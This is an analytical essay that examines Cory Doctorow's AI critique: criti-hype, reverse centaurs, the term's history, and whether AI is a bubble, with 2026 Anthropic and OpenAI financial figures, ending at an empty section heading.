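# Cory Doctorow's critique of AI: doom warnings as marketing, the investment bubble and "reverse centaurs"

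## Cory Doctorow's argument and the origin of "criti-hype"

Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction novelist and digital-rights activist, argues that the boom in artificial intelligence is an investment bubble, a rise in prices and spending that later earnings cannot justify. In his account, AI companies raise money by promising that software will replace workers. He says the software cannot do the work, but employers buy it anyway, and the people who keep their jobs end up serving machines. He also criticizes those who warn that AI could end the world, because he thinks they make the product look stronger than it is and so help to sell it.

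Doctorow comes from Toronto and lives in Southern California and London, according to the Tanner Humanities Center's *Enshittification*, a public conversation with him at the University of Utah. He has worked for nearly 25 years at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for civil liberties online. His book *Enshittification* (October 2025) is named after his word for the way online platforms get worse as their owners take more from users and business customers. His book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* followed on June 23, 2026. He announced it that May in *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"*, where he describes developing it in public, first in essays for his newsletter, Pluralistic, and then in speeches that drew the essays together. The fullest of these speeches is *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, which he gave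 at the University of Washington in December 2025.

Doctorow approaches AI with a view about what science fiction is for. *Let's Get Better at Demanding Better from Tech* (Doctorow, 2018) describes separating a technology from its social and economic context as the genre's "signature move". His novella *Unauthorized Bread* illustrates this with refugees whose toaster will only toast bread its maker has approved. Toasting doesn't require that lock, but someone chose it and the refugees have to live with it. So Doctorow asks of any gadget what it does, whom it does it for and whom it does it to, and he is suspicious of executives who present a business decision as a technical necessity. He says nobody can predict the future, and he reads stories about superintelligent machines as parables about the present.

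When Doctorow applies the question to AI, he can agree both with workers who say it has ruined their jobs and with workers who say it has improved them, because the first group had the tool imposed on them and the second chose it. The method works well for identifying who controls a machine, but it doesn't help determine what the machine can do now or will be able to do in five years, and much of his argument depends on those capabilities.

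### The argument in five steps

Doctorow does not number his steps, but the Washington speech and the announcement of the book give them in much this order:

1. **Dominant technology firms need a growth story.** Investors pay more for the shares of a company that they expect to keep growing, so a firm that already holds most of its market has to keep promising new ones.
2. **The story about AI is that it will replace workers.** The employer fires staff, keeps half of the saved wages and pays the other half to the AI company.
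3. **AI cannot do those jobs, but employers buy it anyway.** It is enough, in Doctorow's formula, that a salesman can convince your boss that it can.
4. **The workers who remain become reverse centaurs.** They assist a machine at its pace and take the blame for its mistakes, like a radiologist who has to sign off an AI's diagnoses faster than anyone could check them.
5. **Warnings of doom make the product look powerful.** An investor who hears that AI could destroy the world may conclude that it could also make a great deal of money.

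He therefore predicts that most of the AI companies will fail and most of their data centers will close or be sold for parts. He expects cheap chips, people who are good at applied statistics, and free models that run on a laptop to remain. He sees some value in the technology, and says that without the bubble people would have been pleasantly surprised by it and called the results "plugins". In his account, executives are trying to win their bets on AI, but their main goal is to keep the market convinced that more growth is coming.

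The steps depend on one another less than the speech suggests, and step 4 depends on the others least. Doctorow was already writing about reverse centaurs in Amazon's warehouses in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. The charge requires only that the machine cannot do the whole job (otherwise the employer would keep nobody on to assist it) and that the employer has enough power to set the terms. Step 2 could also hold without step 1. A start-up with no share price to defend could just as naturally promise employers a smaller wage bill. The need for growth adds a reason to keep making that promise when the results disappoint.

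Doctorow's forecast of a crash, on the other hand, depends heavily on his claim that AI cannot do workers' jobs. If it can, employers will save money and AI companies can collect a share of the savings, although investors might still have paid too much. This claim is also the most likely to become outdated, because the companies replace their models every few months.

Step 5 combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that doom warnings help sell AI, which could be true however capable AI is. The second is that the warnings exaggerate the danger. To support the second claim, Doctorow needs to show that no successor to today's systems could become dangerous, and AI's failures at today's jobs don't show that.

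Some readers accept some steps of Doctorow's argument and reject others. The security writer Daniel Miessler thinks Doctorow is wrong about what AI is, what it can do and where it is heading, and that his advice is therefore harmful. But in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, Miessler calls the reverse centaur a "phenomenal" analogy that captures one of his own main worries.

Another science-fiction writer, Ted Chiang, made a similar argument in "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?", published in the *New Yorker* in 2023. Executives who want to cut jobs can hire the management consultancy McKinsey and then say that they only followed its advice, and Chiang argued that AI could give them the same excuse. His argument doesn't depend on AI being an investment bubble or on the software working badly.

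### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

Ethics Unwrapped's *Enshittification Comes for AI* quotes the book's definitions of a centaur as "a person who is assisted by a machine" and a reverse centaur as "a human who is conscripted into acting as an assistant to a machine". Publishers Weekly's review of the book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, gives a cyclist and someone with a hearing aid as examples of centaurs, and a worker on an assembly line as an example of a reverse centaur. Doctorow considers himself a centaur when his car warns him that he is drifting out of his lane, because he can switch the warning off. The difference is who decides when and how to use the machine, so the same camera and software could serve either arrangement.

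*Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI*, a newsletter post of February 17, 2021, defined a centaur as a system in which a human and a machine do more together than either could alone. By April 2022, in *Revenge of the Chickenized Reverse-Centaurs*, Doctorow had noticed that this definition would also include an Amazon driver in a van full of cameras, since they too do more together than apart. He fixed this by asking which partner is the junior one. When a chess master works with a chess program, the human is the head and the program is the body.

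Doctorow credits the vocabulary to "automation theory", which the book defines as the academic study of automation, but his attribution has varied. In 2021 he credited "automation theorists", while he opened the 2022 essay by placing the term in "AI circles". The record partly supports his account.

In August 2026, members of the American Dialect Society's mailing list looked for the origin of "centaur". Garson O'Toole (2026), in *centaur / reverse centaur*, found a newsgroup thread from December 2001 in which one chess player asks what "Centaur/Advanced chess" is and another explains that it means playing with legal help from a computer. The former world champion Garry Kasparov called this form "advanced chess" and first played it in public in León, Spain, in June 1998. A trade magazine later credited him with the term "centaur" as well, but nobody on the list could confirm it.

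The image is older than computer chess. O'Toole found that the novelist Booth Tarkington used it in 1929 to describe racing drivers and stunt pilots as half man and half machine. At a cybernetics congress in London in 1969, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter imagined a hybrid robot, "a cybernetic Centaur or even Minotaur". The Minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body, so Walter more or less anticipated Doctorow's reverse centaur by half a century, though he was thinking about prosthetics and brain implants and wasn't criticizing employers. Dave Wilton, who had started the thread believing that the sense came from chess, withdrew that claim.

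Researchers also use the word "centaur". *Effective Generative AI* (2024) uses it for a hybrid model that combines formal analytics with human intuition, and its examples include the "centaur weapons" that Robert Work advocated as US deputy secretary of defense. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) applies it to half-human, half-AI agents and models people who rely on the machine too much or too little, a problem studied in automation research. Neither usage specifies whether the human or the AI is in charge. The 2022 paper covers both an AI that improves a human's decisions and an AI that uses a human's help to improve its own, and the second could easily be a reverse centaur in Doctorow's terms.

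The earliest use of "reverse centaur" on the list is in Samothrakis (2021), *Artificial Intelligence inspired methods for the allocation of common goods and services*, from September 2021. Samothrakis gives an economic reason for the arrangement: managing taxi drivers by algorithm is easier than building a self-driving car, so the market drifts toward low-paid people who help machines. Doctorow's post is seven months older, so he may well have coined this term, the politically loaded one of the pair, even though he credited the field with it.

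The chess precedent is also outdated, since a centaur lasts only as long as the human adds something. Doctorow wrote in 2021 that the world's best players were grandmasters paired with software, but at a large open tournament in 2017 an engine playing alone had already finished first, and the best human-computer team came third.

### Vinsel's essay and Facebook's "mind-control ray"

The word "criti-hype" was already available to Doctorow for his charge that doom warnings help the seller. It comes from "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype", which Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, published at the beginning of February 2021. Vinsel used it for criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims about a technology, presents them as dangers, and thereby spreads them. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation in the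 United States, condenses the definition to criticism that both needs and feeds the hype it attacks. The critics Vinsel had in mind need the hype because their warnings would be unimportant if the technology were feeble. He called them "the professional concern trolls of technoculture", a concern troll being someone who makes a show of worry.

His examples included the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary in which former employees of technology firms regret what they built. Both credited social media companies with near-total power over people's minds. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee and the film's central figure, had already given a 2017 talk titled "How a handful of tech companies control billions of minds every day", according to R Street's *Everything that's wrong with social media companies and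 big tech platforms*. The companies' advertising salespeople could have made the same claim to attract customers.

Such criticism points lawmakers at the wrong problem. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* contrasts "wishful worries" about a mythical version of a technology with the "actual agonies" caused by the real one. Its example is Senator Jeff Merkley, who feared that emotion-recognition software would let governments pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. A rule written to prevent that would not affect the employers and detectives who already use the software. The paper concedes that alarming stories can move public opinion and perhaps governments. Vinsel made a similar complaint about his own colleagues in 2024. According to *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary from the education-policy center NEPC, he argued that researchers who publicly denounce technological harm tend to study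 whatever is newly fashionable and overlook technologies that already hurt people.

Doctorow had been arguing against Zuboff since the summer of 2020, in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*. He argued that the powers of manipulation the companies advertise are "essentially an illusion", in the words of the podcast Big Tech, and that their real power comes from monopoly. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) answered in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* that surveillance and monopoly both do damage.

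Doctorow immediately adopted the name Vinsel's essay gave the mistake, in *Criti-Hype*, on February 2, 2021. He developed the Facebook case later that year in *Facebook thrives on criticism of "disinformation"*. Facebook tells advertisers that its data and machine learning can bypass customers' judgment, and its critics say the same technology can get disinformation past voters' judgment. Doctorow parodied the critics' story as one in which Mark Zuckerberg built a mind-control ray to sell fidget spinners and a billionaire then borrowed it to turn your uncle into a conspiracy theorist. He found it odd that people who accuse Facebook of lying about everything else believe it about this. He quoted Facebook board member Peter Thiel, "I'd rather be seen as evil than incompetent," and thought the company could live with the accusation.

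He also had evidence that the ray did not work. In *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype* (April 2022), he cites Procter & Gamble, which stopped spending $100 million a year on online advertising and saw no fall in sales. His main evidence is an experiment in which Facebook tried to raise turnout at a US election among 61 million users, without asking them. It led about 280,000 more people to vote. Doctorow puts the effect at 0.39 percent, or about four extra voters in an average precinct, and expects it to shrink as the novelty wears off.

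The arithmetic is slightly off (280,000 is nearer 0.46 percent of 61 million), and his remark that American elections are not decided by margins of 0.39 percent is wrong. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about a quarter of a point, and Doctorow concedes that 280,000 votes in a single state would have changed several recent results. The experiment is therefore good evidence against mind control but rather weak evidence that Facebook's influence on elections can be ignored. Doctorow argues that the company finds people rather than converting them. For example, it can show cheerleading uniforms to cheerleaders and introduce conspiracy theorists to one another.

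Doctorow's criticism covered AI from the start. His February 2021 post mentions AI scientists who announce that they are about to cause mass unemployment, "seeming to confess to a sin while actually overpromising". His first AI target was therefore a warning about jobs, with no mention of extinction. This is awkward for him because he also warns that people will lose their jobs to AI. The formula in step 3 resolves this tension. If a sales pitch persuades your boss to fire you, the job is gone whether or not the software works, so Doctorow can warn about job losses without endorsing the product.

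By the time of his Washington speech, Doctorow had extended the charge to AI safety, the research and advocacy to prevent serious harm from AI, including loss of human control. "AI bosses love these weirdos", he told the audience, because their warnings make the product look impressive and a ban on ending the world would cost the companies no revenue. Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* also applied Vinsel's idea to warnings of extinction, taking the essay as its starting point.

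### Whether a useful warning is a false one

A warning can help a seller and still be true. An arms manufacturer benefits when its opponents describe how destructive its missiles are, and the missiles are destructive. Finding out whether AI is dangerous requires examining AI itself, because knowing who profits from the belief doesn't settle the question.

Motive does bear on how much weight to give a company's word. Suppose that an AI company would warn of catastrophe just as readily if there were no danger as if there were. In the terms of probability theory, the odds that the danger is real, after hearing the warning, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

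$$\frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{danger})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{no danger})},$$

and here the ratio is 1. A listener who began by giving the danger one chance in ten should stay at one in ten. The self-interested warning is worthless as evidence, which is a long way from being evidence of safety. If the company is even slightly more likely to speak up when the danger is real, the warning counts for something after all. And the discount applies only to people with something to sell.

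Doctorow thought it "entirely possible" that the technology companies believed in their own mind-control ray, so the charge of criti-hype does not require the sellers or the critics to be lying.

The term "criti-hype" can also hide circular reasoning. It means criticism built on inflated claims, so calling a warning criti-hype assumes that it exaggerates rather than proving it. Doctorow showed separately that claims about Facebook were inflated, using an advertiser's sales figures and a measured effect on turnout. His Washington speech gives much weaker support for saying the same of AI doom warnings. He describes language models as word-guessing programs, and compares hoping that a bigger one will become a mind to breeding faster horses until a mare gives birth to a locomotive. The analogy persuades only listeners who already agree that the two kinds of progress are alike.

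*Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum by a longtime admirer, argues that the book is strongest on who controls present-day AI. The review's central complaint is that Doctorow treats this political analysis as evidence that catastrophic risk is imaginary, which the reviewer considers the book's weakest point.

Some critics of the industry raise a different objection. In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer list the usual arguments of AI's opponents, including that the boom is a bubble and that doom talk is advertising, and call them "dangerously inadequate". They point to people who have lost visas because an AI tool flagged something they said. A tool can do this harm even if it doesn't work as advertised. Doctorow could correctly reply that he makes the same point with his reverse centaurs, but that reply relies on the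 fourth step of his argument, not the fifth.

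## The finances of the AI companies: is it a bubble?

Doctorow's case for a bubble starts from the price-to-earnings ratio, the market value of a company's shares divided by its yearly profit. In the Washington speech, which he published on Pluralistic, he gave the retail chain Target a ratio of 10 and Amazon a ratio of 36. (He described the ratio as what investors pay for every dollar a company "brings in", which sounds like sales, but it is based on profit.) Investors pay over three times as much for a dollar of Amazon's profit because they expect that profit to grow. Doctorow calls such a share a growth stock. He uses "mature" for companies like Target that investors expect to stay about the same size.

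Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year. At Amazon's ratio, it is worth $360 billion. If investors decide it has finished growing and price it like Target, it is worth $100 billion. It has lost 72 percent of its value, although its profit hasn't changed. Doctorow puts the usual loss at 75 percent or more, slightly above what his two ratios give.

The fall would also hurt the business itself, because a growth company uses its shares to pay staff and buy other companies. An engineer with $200,000 in shares would be left with about $56,000 and might well leave. Before the fall, the company could buy a $3.6 billion start-up by issuing new shares equal to 1 percent of its stock. Afterward, the same purchase would take 3.6 percent. The company would therefore lose people and acquisitions that might have made it grow again. Doctorow argues that fear of this led executives to promote online video,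 cryptocurrency and the metaverse before they turned to AI.

His example is Facebook. Early in 2022 it told investors that its US growth had been slightly slower than expected, and it lost $240 billion in market value in one day, the largest such loss on record at the time. His 2026 book adds the chip maker Nvidia, which lost $600 billion in a day in 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a much cheaper chatbot. But Nvidia recovered, as Kilian points out in *Cory Doctorow Predicts the AI Bubble Will Burst*, so a large one-day fall is not necessarily permanent. The two falls are good evidence that investors punish growth companies for disappointing them, but weaker evidence about why executives spend so much on AI, since an executive who simply believed in the technology would spend the money too.

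The mechanism fits Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which dominate their markets. It fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well, because neither had a market it already dominated and needed to grow beyond, and the public could not buy shares in either until November 2026.

### Money that goes round in a circle

Some of the growth that investors see is, in Doctorow's account, the same money counted several times. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Doctorow (2025), in *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, gives a deal between Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Simplified, it works like this:

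1. Microsoft gives OpenAI $10 billion worth of time on its servers. Microsoft books an investment, and OpenAI books $10 billion of new capital.
2. OpenAI uses the server time to train and run its models, and books a cost.
3. Microsoft books $10 billion of revenue from a cloud customer.

Microsoft now has $10 billion more in sales and a stake in a fast-growing company, and nobody outside the two firms has paid for anything. Doctorow says Nvidia does much the same when it invests tens of billions in a data-center company that then buys Nvidia's chips.

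This arrangement can be legitimate. Car makers lend people the money to buy their cars, which works as long as the borrowers have wages. Similarly, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is worth $10 billion if OpenAI's customers eventually pay enough. If they don't, Microsoft loses both its investment and one of its biggest customers.

By this measure OpenAI's 2025 accounts looked bad. The technology writer Ed Zitron obtained them and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, close to half of it with Microsoft. It therefore paid Microsoft more than it received from customers, and investors had to cover the shortfall. Doctorow exaggerates when he jokes that the AI companies "endlessly pass around the same $100b IOU", but they do depend on one another for money.

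Anthropic gets more of its money from outside circular deals. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. But some of Anthropic's funding is circular too. Around the time of its share offering, it sold another $26 billion of stock privately to buyers including Microsoft, which also rents it computers, and the chip maker AMD.

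### What the accounts can test

Doctorow has made several claims about the AI companies that figures can check:

- In September 2025 he wrote that the companies "can't be profitable". Their unit economics, meaning what a company earns or loses on each additional customer, were negative, so that growth only added to the losses.
- In the same post he wrote that each generation of AI had cost vastly more than the last, whereas the early web companies got cheaper to run with each generation of technology.
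- In December 2025 he said that seven AI companies made up more than a third of the stock market. His book puts it at 35 percent and expects a crash worse than that of 2008.
- He also said in December 2025 that most of the AI companies would fail.

Doctorow gives no date for the last forecast. He supports it with Stein's Law, that anything that can't go on forever eventually stops, and a few good quarters can't refute that. The claim about unit economics is easier to check, and the best evidence on it comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. The company added third-quarter results a week later.

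Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 in its prospectus, but most of that loss was on paper, so it doesn't settle the bubble question in Doctorow's favor. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, traces $72.4 billion of the loss to convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When investors value the company more highly, the shares it owes those lenders are worth more, and the company records the increase as a loss. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash over the same six months.

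Operating results are more useful here because they leave out such financing effects. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks. For the first two quarters, 赵 relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s numbers in *二季度收入仅增18%！OpenAI“暴雷”，远低于Anthropic*. The third-quarter revenue comes from 中财网's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026), and the third-quarter loss comes from Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

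| 2026 | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result | Anthropic adjusted margin | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | −$1.7bn | −13% | $5.7bn | loss |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | +$1.0bn | 19% | $6.7bn | larger loss |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn | 15% | $10bn | −$13.5bn |

The adjusted margin leaves out pay in shares and charitable donations. Donations are arguably a special case, but pay in shares is a cost to the other shareholders, so the adjusted figure makes the company look more profitable than it is. The two firms also count sales through cloud companies differently, which accounts for part of the gap in revenue.

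These numbers allow a rough test of Doctorow's claim. Anthropic's adjusted costs rose by just under 60 cents for every extra dollar of revenue between the first and second quarters, and by a little over 90 cents between the second and third, so growth was not adding to its losses. Those costs include research and training as well as the computers that serve customers. Unless Anthropic cut its research, serving the extra customers must have cost less than they paid.

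Doctorow had better grounds when he wrote the post. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned about 69 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08. According to Kilian's summary, the book argues that the companies can never make a profit. It came out on June 23, 2026, a week before the end of Anthropic's first quarter with an operating profit.

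After an earlier profit, Anthropic made a loss in the third quarter. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts, and on $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

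According to the prospectus, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. This weakens a reply Doctorow could make to all these figures, that they only prove how well AI sells, since in his account bosses buy software that doesn't work. A good sales pitch explains why a company signs up, but much less easily why it spends nine times as much after a year of using the product. Most of the revenue comes from usage charges, not subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so a customer who loses interest soon pays less.

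As counter-evidence, Doctorow's book quotes an MIT study that found 95 percent of commercial AI deployments had "no measurable impact on profit". The two findings are compatible, because companies may be using a great deal of AI without yet earning anything from it. If so, many of them will eventually review what they spend on it.

OpenAI fits Doctorow's description much better. Its loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.60 in 2025 to about $1.35 in the third quarter of 2026, but its total loss in that quarter alone was nearly two-thirds of its loss for all of 2025. At the end of November, its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The company expected to burn $45 billion in cash over the year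 and was having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the valuation it asked for.

Two flat months are a short record, and OpenAI's revenue growth can change quickly. It was only 18 percent in the second quarter and about 50 percent in the third. The company also had about $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at the current rate of spending. Forlini attributes the stall partly to the poor reception of one model, GPT-6.2, and to competition from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If that is right, some of the customers OpenAI failed to win are paying another AI company. That is bad for OpenAI's investors but isn't much evidence of weak demand for AI as a whole.

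### Cheaper tasks and bigger bills

Doctorow's claim that each generation of AI costs more than the last conflates several kinds of cost. A new model can cost more to develop than the one before and still do a given task more cheaply. DeepSeek's chatbot was much cheaper than its American rivals, and Anthropic lowered some prices when it released new versions of its models in 2026. Lower prices don't prove lower costs, but Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing tripled in the six months before the third quarter. In this respect, AI companies look more like the early web companies than Doctorow suggests.

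Total spending can rise even as the cost of each task falls. If each task costs a tenth as much and customers order twenty times as many, the bill doubles. Customers also tend to move to the newest model and give it longer jobs. Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in one quarter. Doctorow is right that the industry's bills keep growing, but he is wrong to treat this as proof that the product is getting more expensive to provide.

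Falling costs don't automatically become profit, because competitors can match them. Anthropic reported that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. That is under 4 percent of the quarter's sales, so the pressure on prices was mild. It could easily get worse, because several companies now sell similar models.

The cost of running a finished model also has to be separated from the cost of training a new one. A hypothetical company trains a model for $2 billion. The next year customers pay $5 billion to use it, and the computers that serve them cost $2 billion. The company has made $1 billion on the model over its life. But during that second year it also spends $6 billion on training a successor, so it reports a loss of $3 billion. The company can go on reporting a loss every year for years, even though each model brings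 in more than it cost to train and run.

Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026), a firm that collects data on private companies, estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44 percent for the second quarter. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, but before the cost of research and training new models. The operating margin, which also subtracts those expenses, was about 8 percent in the same quarter.

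Skeptics reasonably object that training should count as a running cost, just like electricity, if customers leave as soon as a rival has a better model, because the company then has to train a successor just to keep its existing revenue. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.2 supports this argument. A bullish investor has to believe that the companies will eventually be able to spend less on the next model without losing their customers to rivals that spend more.

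### The bills still to come

The AI companies have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion over about two decades, nearly all of it on computing. OpenAI has committed to spend about $750 billion by the end of 2029. Spread evenly over three years, that would be $250 billion a year, five times what its customers now pay it.

Scherer (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street*, calls Anthropic's commitments hidden debt, worth more than 25 times its annual revenue. Because revenue is growing so fast, the multiple depends heavily on the period used, and at the third quarter's pace it is about 13. "Debt" is a fair word for a large part of the total. Tully found in the October prospectus that 70 percent of $630 billion in computing contracts was non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay for $441 billion of capacity whether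 it uses it or not. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

Other readers of the same prospectus were impressed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company profitable and notes that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. In *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) found that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash at the end of June. But Williams also thinks Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars in yearly revenue to recoup its spending commitments. The optimists and Scherer agree on most of the numbers but disagree about whether revenue will keep growing fast enough to cover the company's costs.

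The AI industry has to grow a lot, according to two estimates that Doctorow cites. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia calculated in 2025 that customers would have to buy $800 billion worth of services over the life of the existing data centers and chips. The consultancy Bain thought the industry needed $2 trillion a year by 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI together now take in roughly $118 billion a year. To reach Bain's figure alone, they would have to double their revenue every year for four years. Other companies will contribute, and Anthropic has recently grown much faster than that, but OpenAI didn't grow at all in October and November.

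The weakest companies are probably the "neoclouds" in between, which borrow money to buy AI chips and then rent them out. Scherer describes how the Australian neocloud Firmus tried to sell shares in October 2026 at a valuation of $30 billion, over 500 times its yearly revenue of $51 million, and had to give up. At the time, the price of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a larger neocloud, implied a 60 percent chance of default within five years. Such prices usually overstate the risk, because the insurer wants a profit for bearing it, but a careful lender would still worry.

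A year earlier, Doctorow had pointed out that data-center companies were using their chips as security for loans. Chips lose value quickly, so a lender who seizes them may recover very little. He weakened the point by adding that tens of thousands of chips normally burn out in a single 54-day training run. He seems to mean Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used about 16,000 chips in total and for which Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions.

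### Anthropic's share offering

By the autumn of 2026, investors were nervous. AI stocks fell in October on a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Scherer argued on November 9 that the market was right to lose confidence and that the offering would pass the risk from Silicon Valley and Wall Street to ordinary people. Doctorow similarly argues that bubbles in general move the savings of people who want a dignified retirement to the richest people in the country.

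Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The final price was above that range, at $83, and the company raised about $81 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering. On December 4 the shares were at about $120, 45 percent above the offer price. Under the November 17 plan, existing shareholders were to sell less than 3 percent of the shares on offer, so almost all the money would go to the company rather than to early investors who wanted to get out. Those investors may still sell later, to the same public that Scherer worries about.

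That price values the company at around $2.2 trillion, more than 200 times its annualized adjusted operating profit for the third quarter. Doctorow's argument about growth stocks therefore applies to Anthropic much better now than when he first made it. PitchBook calculated earlier in 2026 that even a valuation of $965 billion required 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, five to seven times the current pace, with a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent. It estimated that the shares would be worth 70 to 81 percent less if the gross margin were below 35 percent.

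The rise in the price since November isn't evidence against Doctorow, because prices rise in every bubble. Whether this is a bubble depends on the company's future earnings. The figures so far show that an AI company can make money, contrary to his stronger claim, but investors may still have paid too much for such companies.

His forecast of how bad the crash will be is weaker. The seven companies that make up 35 percent of the market are presumably the Magnificent Seven: Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla. Most of them earn most of their money from phones, advertising, online shopping and ordinary software, and would still do so if nobody bought another AI subscription. Doctorow writes of "amputating" the 35 percent, but if all seven instead fell from Amazon's ratio to Target's, the market would lose about a quarter of its value. That would be awful for people close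 to retirement, but American shares lost over half their value between October 2007 and March 2009. For this crash to be worse, the damage would have to spread well beyond the seven, for example through the debts of the data-center companies.

On December 4, when the report of OpenAI's stagnation came out, CoreWeave's shares fell 12 percent and Nvidia's fell 8 percent, although the appearance of Nvidia's chief executive before a Senate committee the day before had also hurt its shares. Shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, hardly moved. Investors seem to have treated the report as bad news for OpenAI and the companies that sell or rent out chips, but not for Anthropic.

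### What would be left after a crash

A crash would show that investors had paid too much, not that the technology was useless. Doctorow illustrates the difference with two earlier bubbles, both of which lost investors' money. WorldCom, a telephone company, cheated its investors on a huge scale around 2000, but the fiber-optic cable from those years is still in the ground, and Doctorow's own fast internet connection runs over some of it. He expects cryptocurrency to leave behind nothing comparable, apart from a few programmers who have learned to write secure code.

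He puts AI somewhere in between. He expects open models, which anyone can download, to survive. They can transcribe recordings, describe images, summarize documents and remove a passerby from a photograph. Visual-effects artists and climate scientists would get powerful chips at a small fraction of their original price.

This last hope is hard to reconcile with his own remark that the chips are obsolete almost as soon as they start working. Fiber lasts for decades, and the owner can make an old cable carry more data by changing the equipment at its ends, but a five-year-old chip is usually just slow. Buildings and power connections might be better salvage. Existing copies of the open models would keep working after a crash, but companies flush with investment paid for much of their training, and it isn't obvious who would pay for the next ones. Amazon, which released its first open model,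 Ergo, in December 2026, could presumably afford to continue if it still wanted to.

Doctorow expects most of the large models to disappear, because it won't be economical to keep the data centers running. That depends mainly on the cost of running a model rather than training one. When a company goes bankrupt, its creditors sell its data centers for whatever they can get, and the buyer doesn't have to earn back what they cost to build. The buyer will keep a model running as long as customers pay more than the electricity, staff and repairs cost. Anthropic's models would very likely cover those costs, since its customers already pay about twice the company's whole computing bill. OpenAI's public figures don't separate the costs well enough to tell. A crash could therefore wipe out the shareholders and stop the training of new models while leaving the existing ones in service, probably at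 a lower price.

Doctorow calls AI "the asbestos in the walls of our technological society". He says finance and the technology monopolies have stuffed it in everywhere, and people will spend a generation digging it out. He imagines companies replacing workers with AI that does the job badly, then losing the AI when the bubble bursts, so that nobody does the work. The comparison fits bad code and bad records, which stay in a company's systems long after anyone remembers where they came from, better than it fits the models. Asbestos is dangerous because it stays in the walls, whereas Doctorow fears that the models will disappear. That would happen only if customers wouldn't pay even what it costs to run them.

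## Amazon's delivery drivers and a freelance writer: people who serve machines

Doctorow can point to reverse centaurs who are already at work, whatever happens to the AI companies' shares. His usual example is an Amazon delivery driver. In the Washington speech, as published on Pluralistic, the driver is surrounded by cameras that monitor for straying eyes and singing, and report missed quotas to the boss. The driver is there only because the van can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the porch.

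### Cameras, apps and scores

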